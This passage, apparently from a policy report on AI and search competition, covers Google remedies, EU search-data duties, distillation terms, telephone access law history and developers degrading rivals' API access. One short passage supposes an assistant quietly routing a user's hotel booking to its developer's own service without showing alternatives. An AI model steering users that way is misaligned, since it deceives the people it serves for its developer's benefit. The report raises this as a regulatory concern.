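AI developers can qualify for the data if one of their product's main functions is answering questions on a wide range of topics. Google had argued that chatbots fell outside the case, but Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia wanted to prevent Google from extending its search monopoly to them. He named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that would have no trouble requalifying. Recipients can use the data to improve their algorithms as well as to answer queries, but may not sell it or pass it on without permission. Google also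 may not make exclusive deals to distribute Gemini, or refuse to license an app such as Maps to a phone maker that won't carry Gemini.

While rivals build their own search engines, Google must sell them its search results for up to 40 percent of their American queries in the first year and a declining share after that. This helps chatbots less than it might, because the duty covers only queries from human users. It excludes "synthetic" queries, which could include searches that an agent writes for itself.

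Mehta refused most of the stronger remedies. Google can keep its Chrome browser and continue paying to be the default search engine. It doesn't have to share its advertising data, the data used to train Gemini, or its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. It also doesn't have to give publishers more choice over how it uses their content. Mehta acknowledged that the payments could weaken the other remedies, but feared that banning them would badly harm the companies that depend on the money. He also thought well-funded AI developers could now challenge Google in a way that earlier search companies could not.

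Critics think he narrowed the data too much. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research group, estimates that Google's index is at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's and argues that the narrowed data may do little good. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) criticises both this remedy and a September 2026 ruling that declined to break up Google's advertising business. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

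Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding, arguing that it competed on the merits (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). Enforcers want to end the default payments. The states argue that if the payments continue, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). In the lower court, the two sides still disagree about how to carry out the remedy, and Google says that enforcers' proposals go beyond what Mehta ordered (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

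### The EU's search-data duty

Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google to offer other search engines anonymised data on queries, clicks, views and rankings on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google opened a licensing programme in March 2024, but the data was on average four and a half months old and left out at least 90 percent of distinct queries. PPC Land reports that the programme attracted one customer, which had bought only a small sample.

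On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified what Google must do. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that chatbots with search functions qualify as search engines. Google had argued that they were virtual assistants, but the Commission answered that their search component crawls, indexes, retrieves and ranks web pages just as a traditional search engine does. The legal definition of a search engine also covers queries on any subject and results in any format.

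To qualify, a company must have offered search in the EU for at least two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Either way, it needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It can use the data to improve how its chatbot finds and ranks web pages, but not to train general-purpose AI models. The American licence does not explicitly ban such training.

The European data will be much fresher than the American data. Google must deliver it in daily batches, as soon as technically feasible after a minimum delay of seven days. Each recipient can have up to five years of access, and Google must keep offering the data for as long as the DMA covers its search engine. The price normally covers the extra cost of sharing plus a reasonable return on the capital used to do it. The data includes searches in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the Commission left Gemini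 for later discussion. Google has until January 2027 to finalise its prices, so it is too early to know how many companies will buy.

### How privacy limits sharing

Search records can reveal illnesses, debts and affairs, and removing names doesn't always hide who made the searches. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names. Within days, reporters identified one woman from her searches.

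Rivals most need rare queries, which are also the hardest to share safely. Google's first European programme released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words within 13 months. Under the Commission's method, Google must instead drop queries that contain rare terms, such as most full names and street addresses, but an unusual combination of common words can still be shared. Google must also remove account details and exact times, and ensure that each user shares a location, device type and language with at least 999 others. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other data and pass independent audits every year.

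These steps leave some risk, and the Commission relies on contracts and audits to reduce it. Google objects that a contract can't make data anonymous if the recipient could still identify people. It said its security team took less than two hours to link queries to named users under the Commission's April draft, which the Commission later revised. Google has a commercial interest in sharing less, but the AOL case shows that there is a real risk of users being identified from their searches.

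In the United States, the enforcers choose the safeguards after consulting the technical committee, and Google then has up to six months to put them in place. When the court decides how many releases to order, it will consider how useful the data remains with the safeguards applied.

### Distillation and no-compete terms

A developer without a rival's data can sometimes learn from the rival's model instead. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its classic form, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next word, by minimising

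−Σ p(w) log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w and q(w) is the student's. Companies that sell access to models reveal few of these probabilities, if any, so a rival usually collects written answers and trains the student to reproduce them.

Distillation can work better than training a small model by trial and error. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by DeepSeek's R1 model. The distilled model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in an American mathematics competition, while a version of the same Alibaba model that DeepSeek trained by trial and error solved 47 percent. That month OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

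OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar terms. Section 1 of the Sherman Act can apply to such a ban because it is part of an agreement. A plaintiff could argue that the ban does more than protect a trade secret, because it stops a paying customer from entering the seller's market. Courts and the US Copyright Office have said that purely machine-made text has no copyright, so the contract forbids copying that copyright law allows. If every leading developer imposes the ban, a newcomer can't avoid it by changing supplier. The ban could cover many businesses, since a general-purpose model competes with almost any other AI product.

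The defence is that a developer would invest less in a model if rivals could cheaply copy what it learned. Unlike the advertisers in *Lorain Journal*, customers remain free to buy from competitors, and they can legally distil some open-weight models, such as R1, whose licence expressly allows it. Under *Trinko*, the developer could generally refuse to sell to a rival at all, so a court may see little harm in a sale with conditions. Legislators and regulators have accepted similar limits. The EU's Data Act bars people who obtain data from a connected device from using it to build a competing device, and the Commission's July decision bars recipients from systematically replicating Google's search results.

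An antitrust challenge to one developer's ban on using its model's answers to train rival models would probably fail while customers have good alternatives. The challenge would be stronger if the few best models all carried such a ban and open-weight models fell far behind. Even then, striking down the ban might achieve little, because the developer could still limit how many answers a suspected rival buys or hide the model's reasoning.

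### How long a copy stays useful

Forced sharing works best for search interactions, because one company holds most of the records and both courts and regulators have a legal basis for acting. Public text needs no sharing order unless websites admit only the largest company's crawler, and in that case giving rivals a list of web addresses would not get them past the block. Publishers own their archives, so an antitrust case over them is more likely to challenge an exclusive licence. Courts and regulators mostly cannot force developers to share agent feedback, because Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act covers only search engines and an American court would first need to find that the developer had broken the law.

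Suppose, for illustration, that search data loses a tenth of its value each month. A single copy would keep 28 percent of its value after a year (0.9¹²). Data delivered with the DMA's minimum delay of seven days would always arrive with about 98 percent of its value, compared with 62 percent for data four and a half months old, the average age in Google's first European programme. A one-time copy of the index should keep its value longer, because many obscure pages seldom change, and it can help a rival catch up on those pages. But Google has often said that about 15 percent of each day's searches are new to it, and an old copy of user data cannot contain those searches.

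A single copy of Bell's patents was useful because the inventions didn't go out of date as quickly as search data does. But free patents didn't help companies that still needed Bell as a customer, and small search engines are in a similar position while Google can outbid them for default placement. Developers such as OpenAI may gain the most from Google's data because they already have their own users and don't depend on those defaults. That would leave control of search with a few large AI companies instead of one.

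## How telephone law made a private network serve its rivals

The 1956 decree opened Bell's patents but left its telephone network closed to competitors. American regulators, courts and legislators took decades more to open the network and tried most of the tools of utility law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which Congress created in 1934, wrote many of the rules.

### The Kingsbury Commitment of 1913

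Alexander Graham Bell's patents began to expire in 1893, and thousands of independent companies entered the telephone business. AT&T's market share fell from 95 percent in 1894 to 49 percent by 1907, according to Pai (2013), in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*. AT&T responded by buying independents and refusing to connect rivals to its lines, so a shop might need two telephones to reach everyone in town.

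The Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against AT&T, which settled in December 1913. AT&T hoped to avoid both a break-up and a government takeover, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. In a letter known as the Kingsbury Commitment, named after the vice-president who wrote it, AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying independent telephone companies, and connect the independents to its long-distance lines.

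In return for the connection, an independent had to send its long-distance calls over AT&T's lines wherever it could, so a long-distance competitor would have had to build a network as extensive as AT&T's. The government also relaxed the ban on acquisitions. From 1917, AT&T could buy a competing company if it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents, according to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*. The companies swapped territories until most places had only one telephone company.

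Pai, who opposes most access rules, concludes that the commitment protected competitors rather than competition. The independents' customers did gain the ability to call across the country. But the independents survived mainly where AT&T had agreed not to compete with them, and they relied on AT&T for every long-distance call.

### Outside devices and data services

For decades, AT&T barred customers from attaching any device that the telephone company had not supplied. Thomas Carter's company sold a device called the Carterfone, which connected a telephone caller to someone on a two-way radio when an operator placed a telephone handset in its cradle. Dealers and distributors bought about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. When Bell companies told customers that the device was forbidden, Carter filed an antitrust suit. The court sent the dispute to the FCC, which it considered better qualified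 to judge the technical questions.

AT&T argued that it could not take responsibility for the network without controlling every part of it. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected that argument and struck down AT&T's ban on outside devices entirely, because it covered harmless equipment as well as harmful. AT&T could still publish technical standards and revise them as the network changed, and device makers would have to comply with the revisions.

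AT&T's next tariff allowed outside devices but reserved dialling equipment for the telephone company, as the FCC noted in 1969. Customers also had to pay AT&T for a unit that connected their device to the network. In 1975 the FCC began to replace this arrangement with a registration system, under which anyone could plug an approved device into a standard jack. Competitors needed that jack to make much use of the legal principle Carter had won seven years earlier.

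By then, businesses were using telephone lines to reach distant computers. In 1966 the FCC had opened the first of its Computer Inquiries, a series of proceedings on how to regulate these data services. Its 1971 decision let large telephone companies sell data processing only through a subsidiary with its own equipment, officers and accounts. AT&T could not enter the market at all, because the 1956 decree confined it to communications. The FCC planned to decide case by case how to classify services that mixed communication with computing, but this became impractical as cheap microprocessors put computing into ordinary terminals.

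The second inquiry produced a simpler rule in 1980. It kept common carriage regulation for basic service, which carried information without changing it, and exempted enhanced service, which covered everything else. A telephone company that owned its lines and sold enhanced services had to offer the underlying transmission to competitors on the same terms, and AT&T had to run its enhanced services through a separate company. An internet provider could therefore reach customers over telephone lines without asking the telephone company to approve its business.

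Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, credits these decisions with contributing to the internet's success. Blevins (2016), in *The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"*, thinks they receive too much credit, because the FCC did not settle the main rules until 1980, when data services were already growing. Blevins gives more weight to earlier decisions that let customers attach devices, share and resell lines, and connect private networks. In Blevins's view, the threat of new competitors mattered most, because it pushed AT&T to improve lines that were too slow and expensive for computers. A rule requiring equal treatment could not have done that, since AT&T could have complied by offering everyone the same poor service.

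### MCI's fight for local connections

MCI was one of those new competitors. In 1963 its predecessor asked the FCC for permission to build a chain of microwave towers between Chicago and St Louis and sell private long-distance lines to businesses. AT&T opposed the application, and the FCC took until 1969 to approve it. MCI still needed AT&T's local wires to reach its customers' offices.

AT&T supplied some connections but refused those that passed through its local switches, and MCI could not offer some of its planned services without them. At the end of 1973, a federal court ordered AT&T to provide them. When an appeals court cancelled the order the following April, AT&T had MCI's customers disconnected on 24 hours' notice. Eight days after the appeals court's ruling, the FCC ordered AT&T to restore the service, and AT&T did so within ten days.

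MCI's antitrust suit, filed in March 1974, took much longer. In 1980 a jury awarded MCI $600 million, which the judge tripled to $1.8 billion as the Clayton Act requires. In *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983), the Seventh Circuit upheld the finding that AT&T had unlawfully refused the connections, but it overturned other findings and ordered a new trial on damages. In 1985 a second jury awarded $37.8 million, or about $113 million after tripling.

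The 1983 judgment set out the four-part essential facilities test that later courts have used, and the local network met it easily. AT&T had complete control of the wires, and MCI could not have laid millions of miles of cable even if regulators had allowed it. AT&T had refused to connect MCI and could give no technical or business reason.

*The Essential Facilities Doctrine* criticises the test as circular, because a court must already believe a facility is essential before it can apply the four parts. It also cites the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda, who objected that the doctrine starts by treating every business asset as open to sharing. The local telephone network suited the doctrine because regulators already treated it as a monopoly and the FCC had ordered the connections. The judges therefore did not have to design an interface or supervise its use.

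### The break-up of the Bell System

The Justice Department brought its own suit in 1974. At the time, Bell had more than 85 percent of local service, 85 percent of long distance and 82 percent of telephone equipment, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). William Baxter, who led the case from 1981, thought regulation itself gave Bell a reason to exclude rivals.

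A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a customer pays $15 a month for long distance, the long-distance carrier spends $5 on its own lines, and carrying the calls over the local network costs the network's owner $4. The owner earns $6 from each of its own long-distance customers:

15 − 5 − 4 = 6

If the owner can charge a rival $10 for local access, it also earns $6 from each of the rival's customers ($10 − $4), so it has little reason to shut the rival out. But if a regulator caps the charge at $5, the owner earns only $1 from each of those customers. It can then gain $5 a month per customer by making the rival's service bad enough that the customer switches. A price cap on cloud computing would create a similar incentive for a provider that also sells its own AI models. An unregulated owner may still exclude a rival that could threaten its monopoly, as Microsoft did with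 rival browsers.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) addressed the incentive by splitting up AT&T. AT&T kept long distance, Western Electric and the main research laboratories but gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional companies on 1 January 1984. These regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier access "equal in type, quality, and price" to what AT&T received. Before the change, an MCI customer often had to dial more than twenty digits to make a call.

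The decree barred the regional companies from long distance, information services and manufacturing. A company could escape a restriction by showing that there was no substantial possibility it could use its local monopoly to impede competition in the market it sought to enter. Judge Harold Greene supervised the decree for more than a decade.

Competitors grew quickly, and AT&T's share of long-distance carriers' revenue fell from 90 percent in 1984 to slightly less than half in 1997 (FCC 1999). Once the local companies could choose their own suppliers, Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

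Watzinger and Schnitzer also compared patenting in Bell's fields with patenting in similar technologies where Bell had not been active. After the break-up, American inventors filed about 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from this comparison, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 31 percent. Bell's successor companies filed about 24 percent fewer, but the number of their most important inventions did not fall. Unlike the 1956 decree, the break-up increased innovation in telecommunications itself, where inventors could now sell to the independent local companies.

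The effect on prices is less clear. Noll (1997), in *A Study of Long-distance Rates*, plotted AT&T's charges for a call between New York and Los Angeles from 1915 to 1993. They fell fairly steadily for most of that time, and neither competition nor the break-up changed the trend. Noll credited better technology. Between 1984 and 1992, the access charges that AT&T paid to local companies fell by $2.5 billion a year, while its spending on sales and advertising rose by $1.3 billion. The Los Angeles Times article *Rivals Wince in Pain as FCC Squeezes AT&T* reported that the consultant Lee Selwyn argued in 1987 that regulators, not competitors, had produced all the price cuts so far. Part of the saving came from moving costs onto local bills.

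A long price trend can't show what AT&T would have charged without competitors, and the largest customers did not pay list prices. An FTC study estimated that removing all controls on AT&T's prices in 1991 would have cost the economy at most $199 million, which suggests that competition was already restraining AT&T. The FCC found that long-distance carriers' average revenue per minute fell from 15 cents in 1992 to 6 cents in 2006. Still, the evidence that the break-up helped new companies enter the market is stronger than the evidence that it lowered prices, and entry matters more for the concentration of power.

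Restrictions on the Bell companies also delayed useful products. The FCC refused to let them offer voice messaging until 1990. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated that this delay cost $5 billion a year, according to an article from Brookings, a research institute.

### The 1996 Act and the return of large telephone companies

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the decree and was meant to bring competition to local service. It required the local companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals, including the wire into a customer's home, rather than splitting the companies again. It also stopped states from granting exclusive local franchises.

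The FCC based the rents on what an efficient company would spend to build the network now, regardless of what the owner had spent. Suppose a line cost $1,200 to install but would cost $800 today. If capital costs come to 15 percent a year, the rent is $10 a month (0.15 × 800 ÷ 12) instead of $15. The difference would be much larger for AI chips, because newer ones do far more computing for the same money. An owner might never recover the price of its older chips unless the regulator let it charge for their rapid loss of value.

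The Act also rewarded local companies for opening their networks by letting them sell long-distance service. *Does Bell Company Entry into Long-Distance Telecommunications Benefit Consumers?* explains that the Act kept the decree's ban on long distance but let a Bell company have it lifted in a given state by convincing the FCC that it had opened its local network there. Verizon gained approval for New York in December 1999, around the time its rivals began to complain about unfilled orders.

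The local companies challenged the leasing rules in court for years. The Supreme Court upheld the pricing method in 2002, but courts repeatedly struck down the FCC's decisions about which parts of the network the companies had to share. In December 2004 the FCC ended the duty to lease a complete local service to competitors who wanted to serve households. New entrants' share of local lines peaked at 19.1 percent in June 2005 and fell to 17.1 percent by the end of 2006, according to Telecompetitor's *CLECs Losing Local Loop Market Share*.

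In 2005 SBC, one of the regional Bell companies, bought AT&T and took its name. Verizon completed its purchase of MCI in January 2006. The two largest long-distance carriers then belonged to companies that owned local networks. By the end of 2006, the new AT&T included four of the original seven regional companies and Verizon included two.

Stronger competition for local service came from cable and mobile networks, which did not have to lease the old wires. By 2013 more than a third of households had only mobile telephones, according to Pai, who treats this as proof that regulators can't plan competition. Leasing may have failed because low rents discouraged entrants from building networks, or because the FCC withdrew the leasing requirement before entrants had enough customers to justify building. The share figures alone don't show which. AT&T and Verizon also owned the two largest mobile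 networks, so some of this competition came from companies that owned the old wires.

### How courts narrowed the duty to deal

Antitrust law has long let companies choose their customers. The Justice Department traces that freedom to a 1919 Supreme Court decision, which protected it "in the absence of any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly". The Court applied that exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The larger ski company had refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at the full retail price, and had rejected vouchers guaranteed by a local bank. The rival's share of Aspen skiing fell from about 20 percent to 11 percent within four years. The rival won $7.5 million after the court tripled its damages.

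A jury could infer that the larger company expected to profit later from its rival's weakness. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court found no such evidence against Verizon. Verizon leased parts of its network to rivals only because the 1996 Act required it to, so its reluctance to lease them at a regulated price was weak evidence that it was giving up profit to destroy a competitor.

This reasoning treats a company that opens its network and later closes it more harshly than one that never opens it, so a well-advised company may conclude that it is safer never to open its network.

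In *Trinko*, the Court also relied on the fact that regulators had already investigated and penalised Verizon. It reasoned that an antitrust suit adds little when a regulator can prevent and correct harm to competition, and that the suit may punish legitimate conduct by mistake. The 1996 Act left the antitrust laws unchanged, which the Court read as preserving existing claims without creating new ones. The Court also thought judges were badly suited to setting prices and supervising daily cooperation between rivals.

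Cloud providers and AI developers have no American regulator comparable to the FCC, so the Court's argument about existing regulation would not protect them, but the rest of its reasoning would. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected Novell's claim that Microsoft, its rival, had unlawfully withdrawn technical information Novell needed to write software for Windows 95. Like the defendant in *Aspen Skiing*, Microsoft had earlier cooperated with its rival, but Novell could not show that Microsoft gave up short-term profit by stopping.

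### The 2025 net neutrality ruling

The FCC tried to apply common carriage to broadband through net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic or charging websites for faster delivery. It adopted the rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. To impose them, it had to classify broadband as a "telecommunications service", because the 1996 Act exempts "information services" from common carriage.

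In January 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled that broadband is an information service and set aside the 2024 rules. Another appeals court had upheld the 2015 version, largely because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, so the Sixth Circuit decided for itself what the statute meant.

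The 1982 decree defined an information service as a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing" or making available information over telecommunications. Congress put almost the same words into the 1996 Act. The decree used the definition to bar the local monopolies from a new industry, and the Act's version now prevents the FCC from regulating internet providers as common carriers.

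Cloud computing and AI models fit the definition better than broadband does, because they store, process and generate information. The FCC almost certainly can't make their owners common carriers without a new law from Congress. The ruling does not stop Congress from passing one, and states may have some room to act. California has had its own net neutrality law since 2018, and a federal appeals court refused to block it in 2022.

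### When access rules work

Access rules worked best where outsiders could connect at a fixed point and measure what they received. The 1982 decree defined equal access partly by signal quality and the probability that a busy network would block a call, both of which engineers could test. Leasing local lines was harder, because moving one household to a competitor could require the line owner's computers to process the order and both companies' technicians to coordinate the work. The complaint in *Trinko* was about that ordering system.

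A regulator also had to be available to act when a network owner changed its behaviour. The FCC restored MCI's connections within weeks, while the antitrust case lasted more than a decade. But the FCC had taken six years to approve MCI's first route, and seven years after *Carterfone* to begin providing a practical way to connect devices.

The network owner's incentives may have mattered most. After 1984, a local telephone company earned the same access charge whether AT&T or MCI carried a call. But under the 1996 Act, it usually lost a customer each time it leased a line to a competitor. Regulators could order it to cooperate, but they had to check that it complied with each order.

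McNish's *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* proposes a similar test for deciding which technology to regulate as a utility. Regulators would look at particular assets, not whole companies, and ask whether large scale or network effects favour a single supplier, whether the product is much the same whoever supplies it, and whether regulators can separate it from competitive businesses. They would also wait until the monopoly had lasted for some time and intervene only for an important public purpose.

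Rented AI chips meet several of these conditions. Customers already reach them through established software interfaces, and a regulator could measure how many hours of computing each customer received and how long it waited. But several companies supply them, so a natural monopoly is harder to prove. Separation would also be harder than it was for telephones. When AT&T and a local company shared equipment, the 1982 decree gave it to whichever used it more. A cloud provider can rent a chip to an outside developer one day and use it to train its own model the next, so past use would be a poor guide to which business should own it.

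## Access to AI models sold to others or kept in-house

Before its break-up, AT&T sold long-distance service in competition with companies that needed its local wires, so it had a reason to serve them badly. Some AI developers are in a similar position. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models through a programming interface (API) to companies that build coding tools, and it also sells a competing tool, Claude Code.

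A developer can also keep a model for its own staff. Most laws on access then don't apply, because the developer has no customers to treat unfairly.

### Ways to weaken a rival that is also a customer

Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, expect the harm to rivals to come from small, persistent differences in service rather than from a refusal to serve them. A developer that refused would lose a paying customer and attract attention. It could process requests from its own application first, so that the rival's users wait longer, or limit how many requests the rival may send each minute and how much text each can contain. It could also release a new model or feature in its own application weeks before offering it through the API. Customers can't see the queue, and the developer can attribute these differences to a chip shortage or the need to prevent abuse.

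An assistant that chooses tools for its users could also favor its developer's own services. For example, when a user asks it to book a hotel, it might pass the task to its developer's travel service without showing the user any alternatives.

These tactics work best once customers depend on the model. Besanson and Celani borrow the phrase "open early / closed late" from a speech by Melissa Holyoak, then a commissioner at the FTC, for developers that offer generous access at first and worse terms later. In a companion paper with the same main title, Besanson (2026) calculates how far a developer could go. It can worsen the service until the customer would do equally well by leaving:

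profit from staying = profit with another supplier − cost of switching

Suppose a start-up could earn $1 million next year by switching to another developer's model, but would have to spend $300,000 rewriting its software. It will stay with its current developer as long as it expects to earn more than $700,000 by staying.

Sudden cut-offs are easier to document than delays. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the coding start-up Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also cited a shortage of computing capacity. The purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access after another start-up, Cognition, bought it in July.

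In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API, saying OpenAI's engineers had broken its ban on using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

Price can have a similar effect. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside coding tools from running on flat-rate Claude subscriptions, a use its terms did not permit. Heavy users of those tools then faced API charges that could be much higher, while Claude Code's users kept the flat rate. Internet providers made a similar complaint about AT&T's wholesale prices in the case they lost in 2009.

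The evidence of hidden degradation is much weaker. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, some developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse and suspected Anthropic of moving computing capacity to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson treats the suspicion as untested, because an ordinary capacity shortage or a change in how people used the model could look the same from outside. The complaints also don't show that rivals received worse service than Anthropic's own applications.

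### When worse service is profitable

Suppose a developer earns $12 a month in API profit from each user of a rival's coding tool, and $40 from each user of its own tool. The developer slows the rival's service, and 1,000 of the rival's users leave. Of these, 400 move to the developer's tool and 600 to tools that run on other models.

API profit lost: 1,000 × $12 = $12,000 a month

Application profit gained: 400 × $40 = $16,000 a month

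The developer comes out $4,000 ahead, and would break even if only 300 users moved to its tool. But if the rival started with 10,000 users and responds by moving the remaining 9,000 to another developer's model, the loss of API profit rises to $120,000, and the developer loses far more than it gains by slowing the service.

Besanson expresses this trade-off as a condition. A developer gives its own application better service than its rivals' applications when

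α · m · s₀ · [(1 − s₀) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

The left side measures what the developer gains by slightly improving its own service and slightly worsening a rival's. In it, α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the model, m is the developer's profit margin on its own application, s₀ is that application's market share, and s is each rival's market share.

The right side measures the API revenue at risk, where p is the API price, ρ is the probability that a rival uses the API, η is how sensitive that probability is to service quality, and q is the quality the rival receives.

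A developer has more reason to discriminate against rivals that use its model when its own applications are more profitable, and less reason when those rivals can easily switch to another supplier or when the API price is high. As with telephone networks, a regulator that capped the price without checking the quality of access could make discrimination worse.

According to Besanson, about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and the API, so it would gain little by worsening that service to help its consumer chatbot. Coding tools are a greater concern because Claude Code had 54 percent of that market.

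Besanson's estimates for individual companies are less convincing. The paper reports a predicted gap of about 0.27 between the service Google gives itself and the service it gives rivals, on a scale from 0 to 1. But with the paper's values for Google (α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and 20 rivals), the left side of the condition can't exceed 0.084, whatever the market shares. The predicted gap must be even smaller, because the formula subtracts the API revenue at risk. This discrepancy also undermines the paper's central estimate of $66 billion in annual harm across the industry, which relies partly on such gaps.

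American antitrust law would have difficulty reaching this conduct. A developer that already sells to its rivals is closer to the ski company in *Aspen Skiing* than to Verizon in *Trinko*, but section 2 of the Sherman Act also requires monopoly power. Besanson puts Anthropic's share of the business API market at 32 percent, OpenAI's at 25 percent and Google's at 20 percent, none of them close to half. These figures match a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

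EU competition law goes further once a company is dominant. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car dashboards. The court held that the refusal could be illegal even if the app could survive without Android Auto, because Google had opened the software to other companies' apps. The same reasoning might apply to a dominant AI developer that has opened its model through an API.

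### A duty to treat customers equally

Besanson and Celani propose three duties for developers whose models have become bottlenecks:

- Equal service: a developer may not give its own applications materially better service than similar outside customers, after allowing for differences in cost and risk.
- Transparent routing: an assistant must keep records of which tools it could have chosen, which it chose, and whether a commercial deal influenced the choice.
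- Non-discriminatory terms: similar customers must receive fair and reasonable terms, with a fast way to settle disputes.

The duties would apply only where many products depend on a model, the closest substitutes are worse, and the developer competes with its own customers. Auditors would repeatedly send comparable requests through the developer's application and through the API. They might flag a difference of more than 15 percent in the slowest response times, or in how often the system rejects requests, if the difference lasted a week without a documented reason. For example, if 95 percent of requests from the developer's application finished within 2 seconds, 95 percent of a rival's requests should finish within 2.3 seconds.

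This approach works better than price regulation for products that change every month. A regulator that calculated a fair price for one model would have to recalculate it when the developer replaced that model, but auditors can compare two ways of accessing any model on the same day.

New features are harder to regulate. Developers often build them for their own applications first, and a version for outside customers may need more work. A rule requiring simultaneous release would delay the feature for everyone. But if features arrive monthly and the developer may withhold each one from customers for three months, its own application will always be ahead. Any permitted head start would have to be shorter than the usual gap between releases.

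Auditors would also have to separate the AI model's performance from that of the software around it. An application may have its own search system and stored answers, which make it faster even if the model's provider doesn't discriminate. Besanson therefore suggests a tolerance of 10 to 15 percent in the comparison, but that range is a policy judgement rather than a result of Besanson's theoretical model.

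A developer has to be able to cut off a customer immediately if that customer is using the model to attack computer networks. The proposal therefore exempts measures to prevent abuse, but a developer could also use that exemption to justify cutting off a competitor. AT&T once defended its ban on outside devices as necessary to protect the telephone network, and the FCC replaced the ban with technical standards that applied to everyone.

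A rule could require AI developers to publish the safety criteria they apply to customers and to hold their own applications to the same criteria. A developer could suspend a customer immediately but would have to justify the decision to an independent reviewer within days. The reviewer would need access to confidential evidence, because publishing some details of an attack would help other attackers.

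Even a well-enforced duty would leave the developer in control of what the model can do and what most customers pay for it. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, modelled a developer that supplies two competing companies but sells no applications itself. In their model, policies to strengthen competition on quality between the two companies always helped consumers, but also raised the developer's profits and lowered those of the two companies. A policy can therefore benefit consumers while strengthening the developer that other companies depend on.

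### Are frontier models a natural monopoly?

Utility regulation would be easier to justify if the market could support only one frontier developer. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly. Training was expensive, but serving another customer cost little, so the average cost fell as the number of customers grew:

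average cost = training cost / number of customers + cost of serving each customer

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $50 a year. One developer with 10 million customers has an average cost of $150 per customer in the first year. If two developers each spend $1 billion on training and split the customers equally, their average cost is $250 per customer. Vipra and Korinek added that the first company to enter would gain an advantage, and that computing power, data and skilled researchers were scarce.

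Vipra and Korinek expected one developer or a small number to end up leading the market, and suggested regulating them somewhat like utilities, with rules on prices, quality and equal access. They also expected strong competition among less capable models. At the time, OpenAI's ChatGPT received far more visits than its competitors. In a leaked memo, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection from competitors, but Vipra and Korinek thought the engineer underestimated the barriers to entry at the frontier.

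No single developer has taken over the market since then. Besanson reports that Anthropic's share of the business API market rose from about 12 percent in 2023 to 32 percent, ahead of OpenAI. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all selling leading models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best closed model on sale. Vipra and Korinek were right about competition behind the frontier, and there are still few companies at the frontier. At Besanson's shares, the three largest sellers alone add 2,049 points to the HHI (32² + 25² + 20²), enough for the market to count as highly concentrated.

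The leader has not pulled away partly because staying ahead means paying for increasingly expensive new models, while its earlier models become cheaper to match. In April 2025 Forethought cited estimates that each year the cost of developing a frontier model was rising 2.5-fold and the computing needed to reach any given level of ability was falling by two-thirds. On those trends, if a frontier model costs $900 million now, a frontier model in two years will cost about $5.6 billion. By then, matching today's model will take a ninth of the computing, or about $100 million worth at today's prices.

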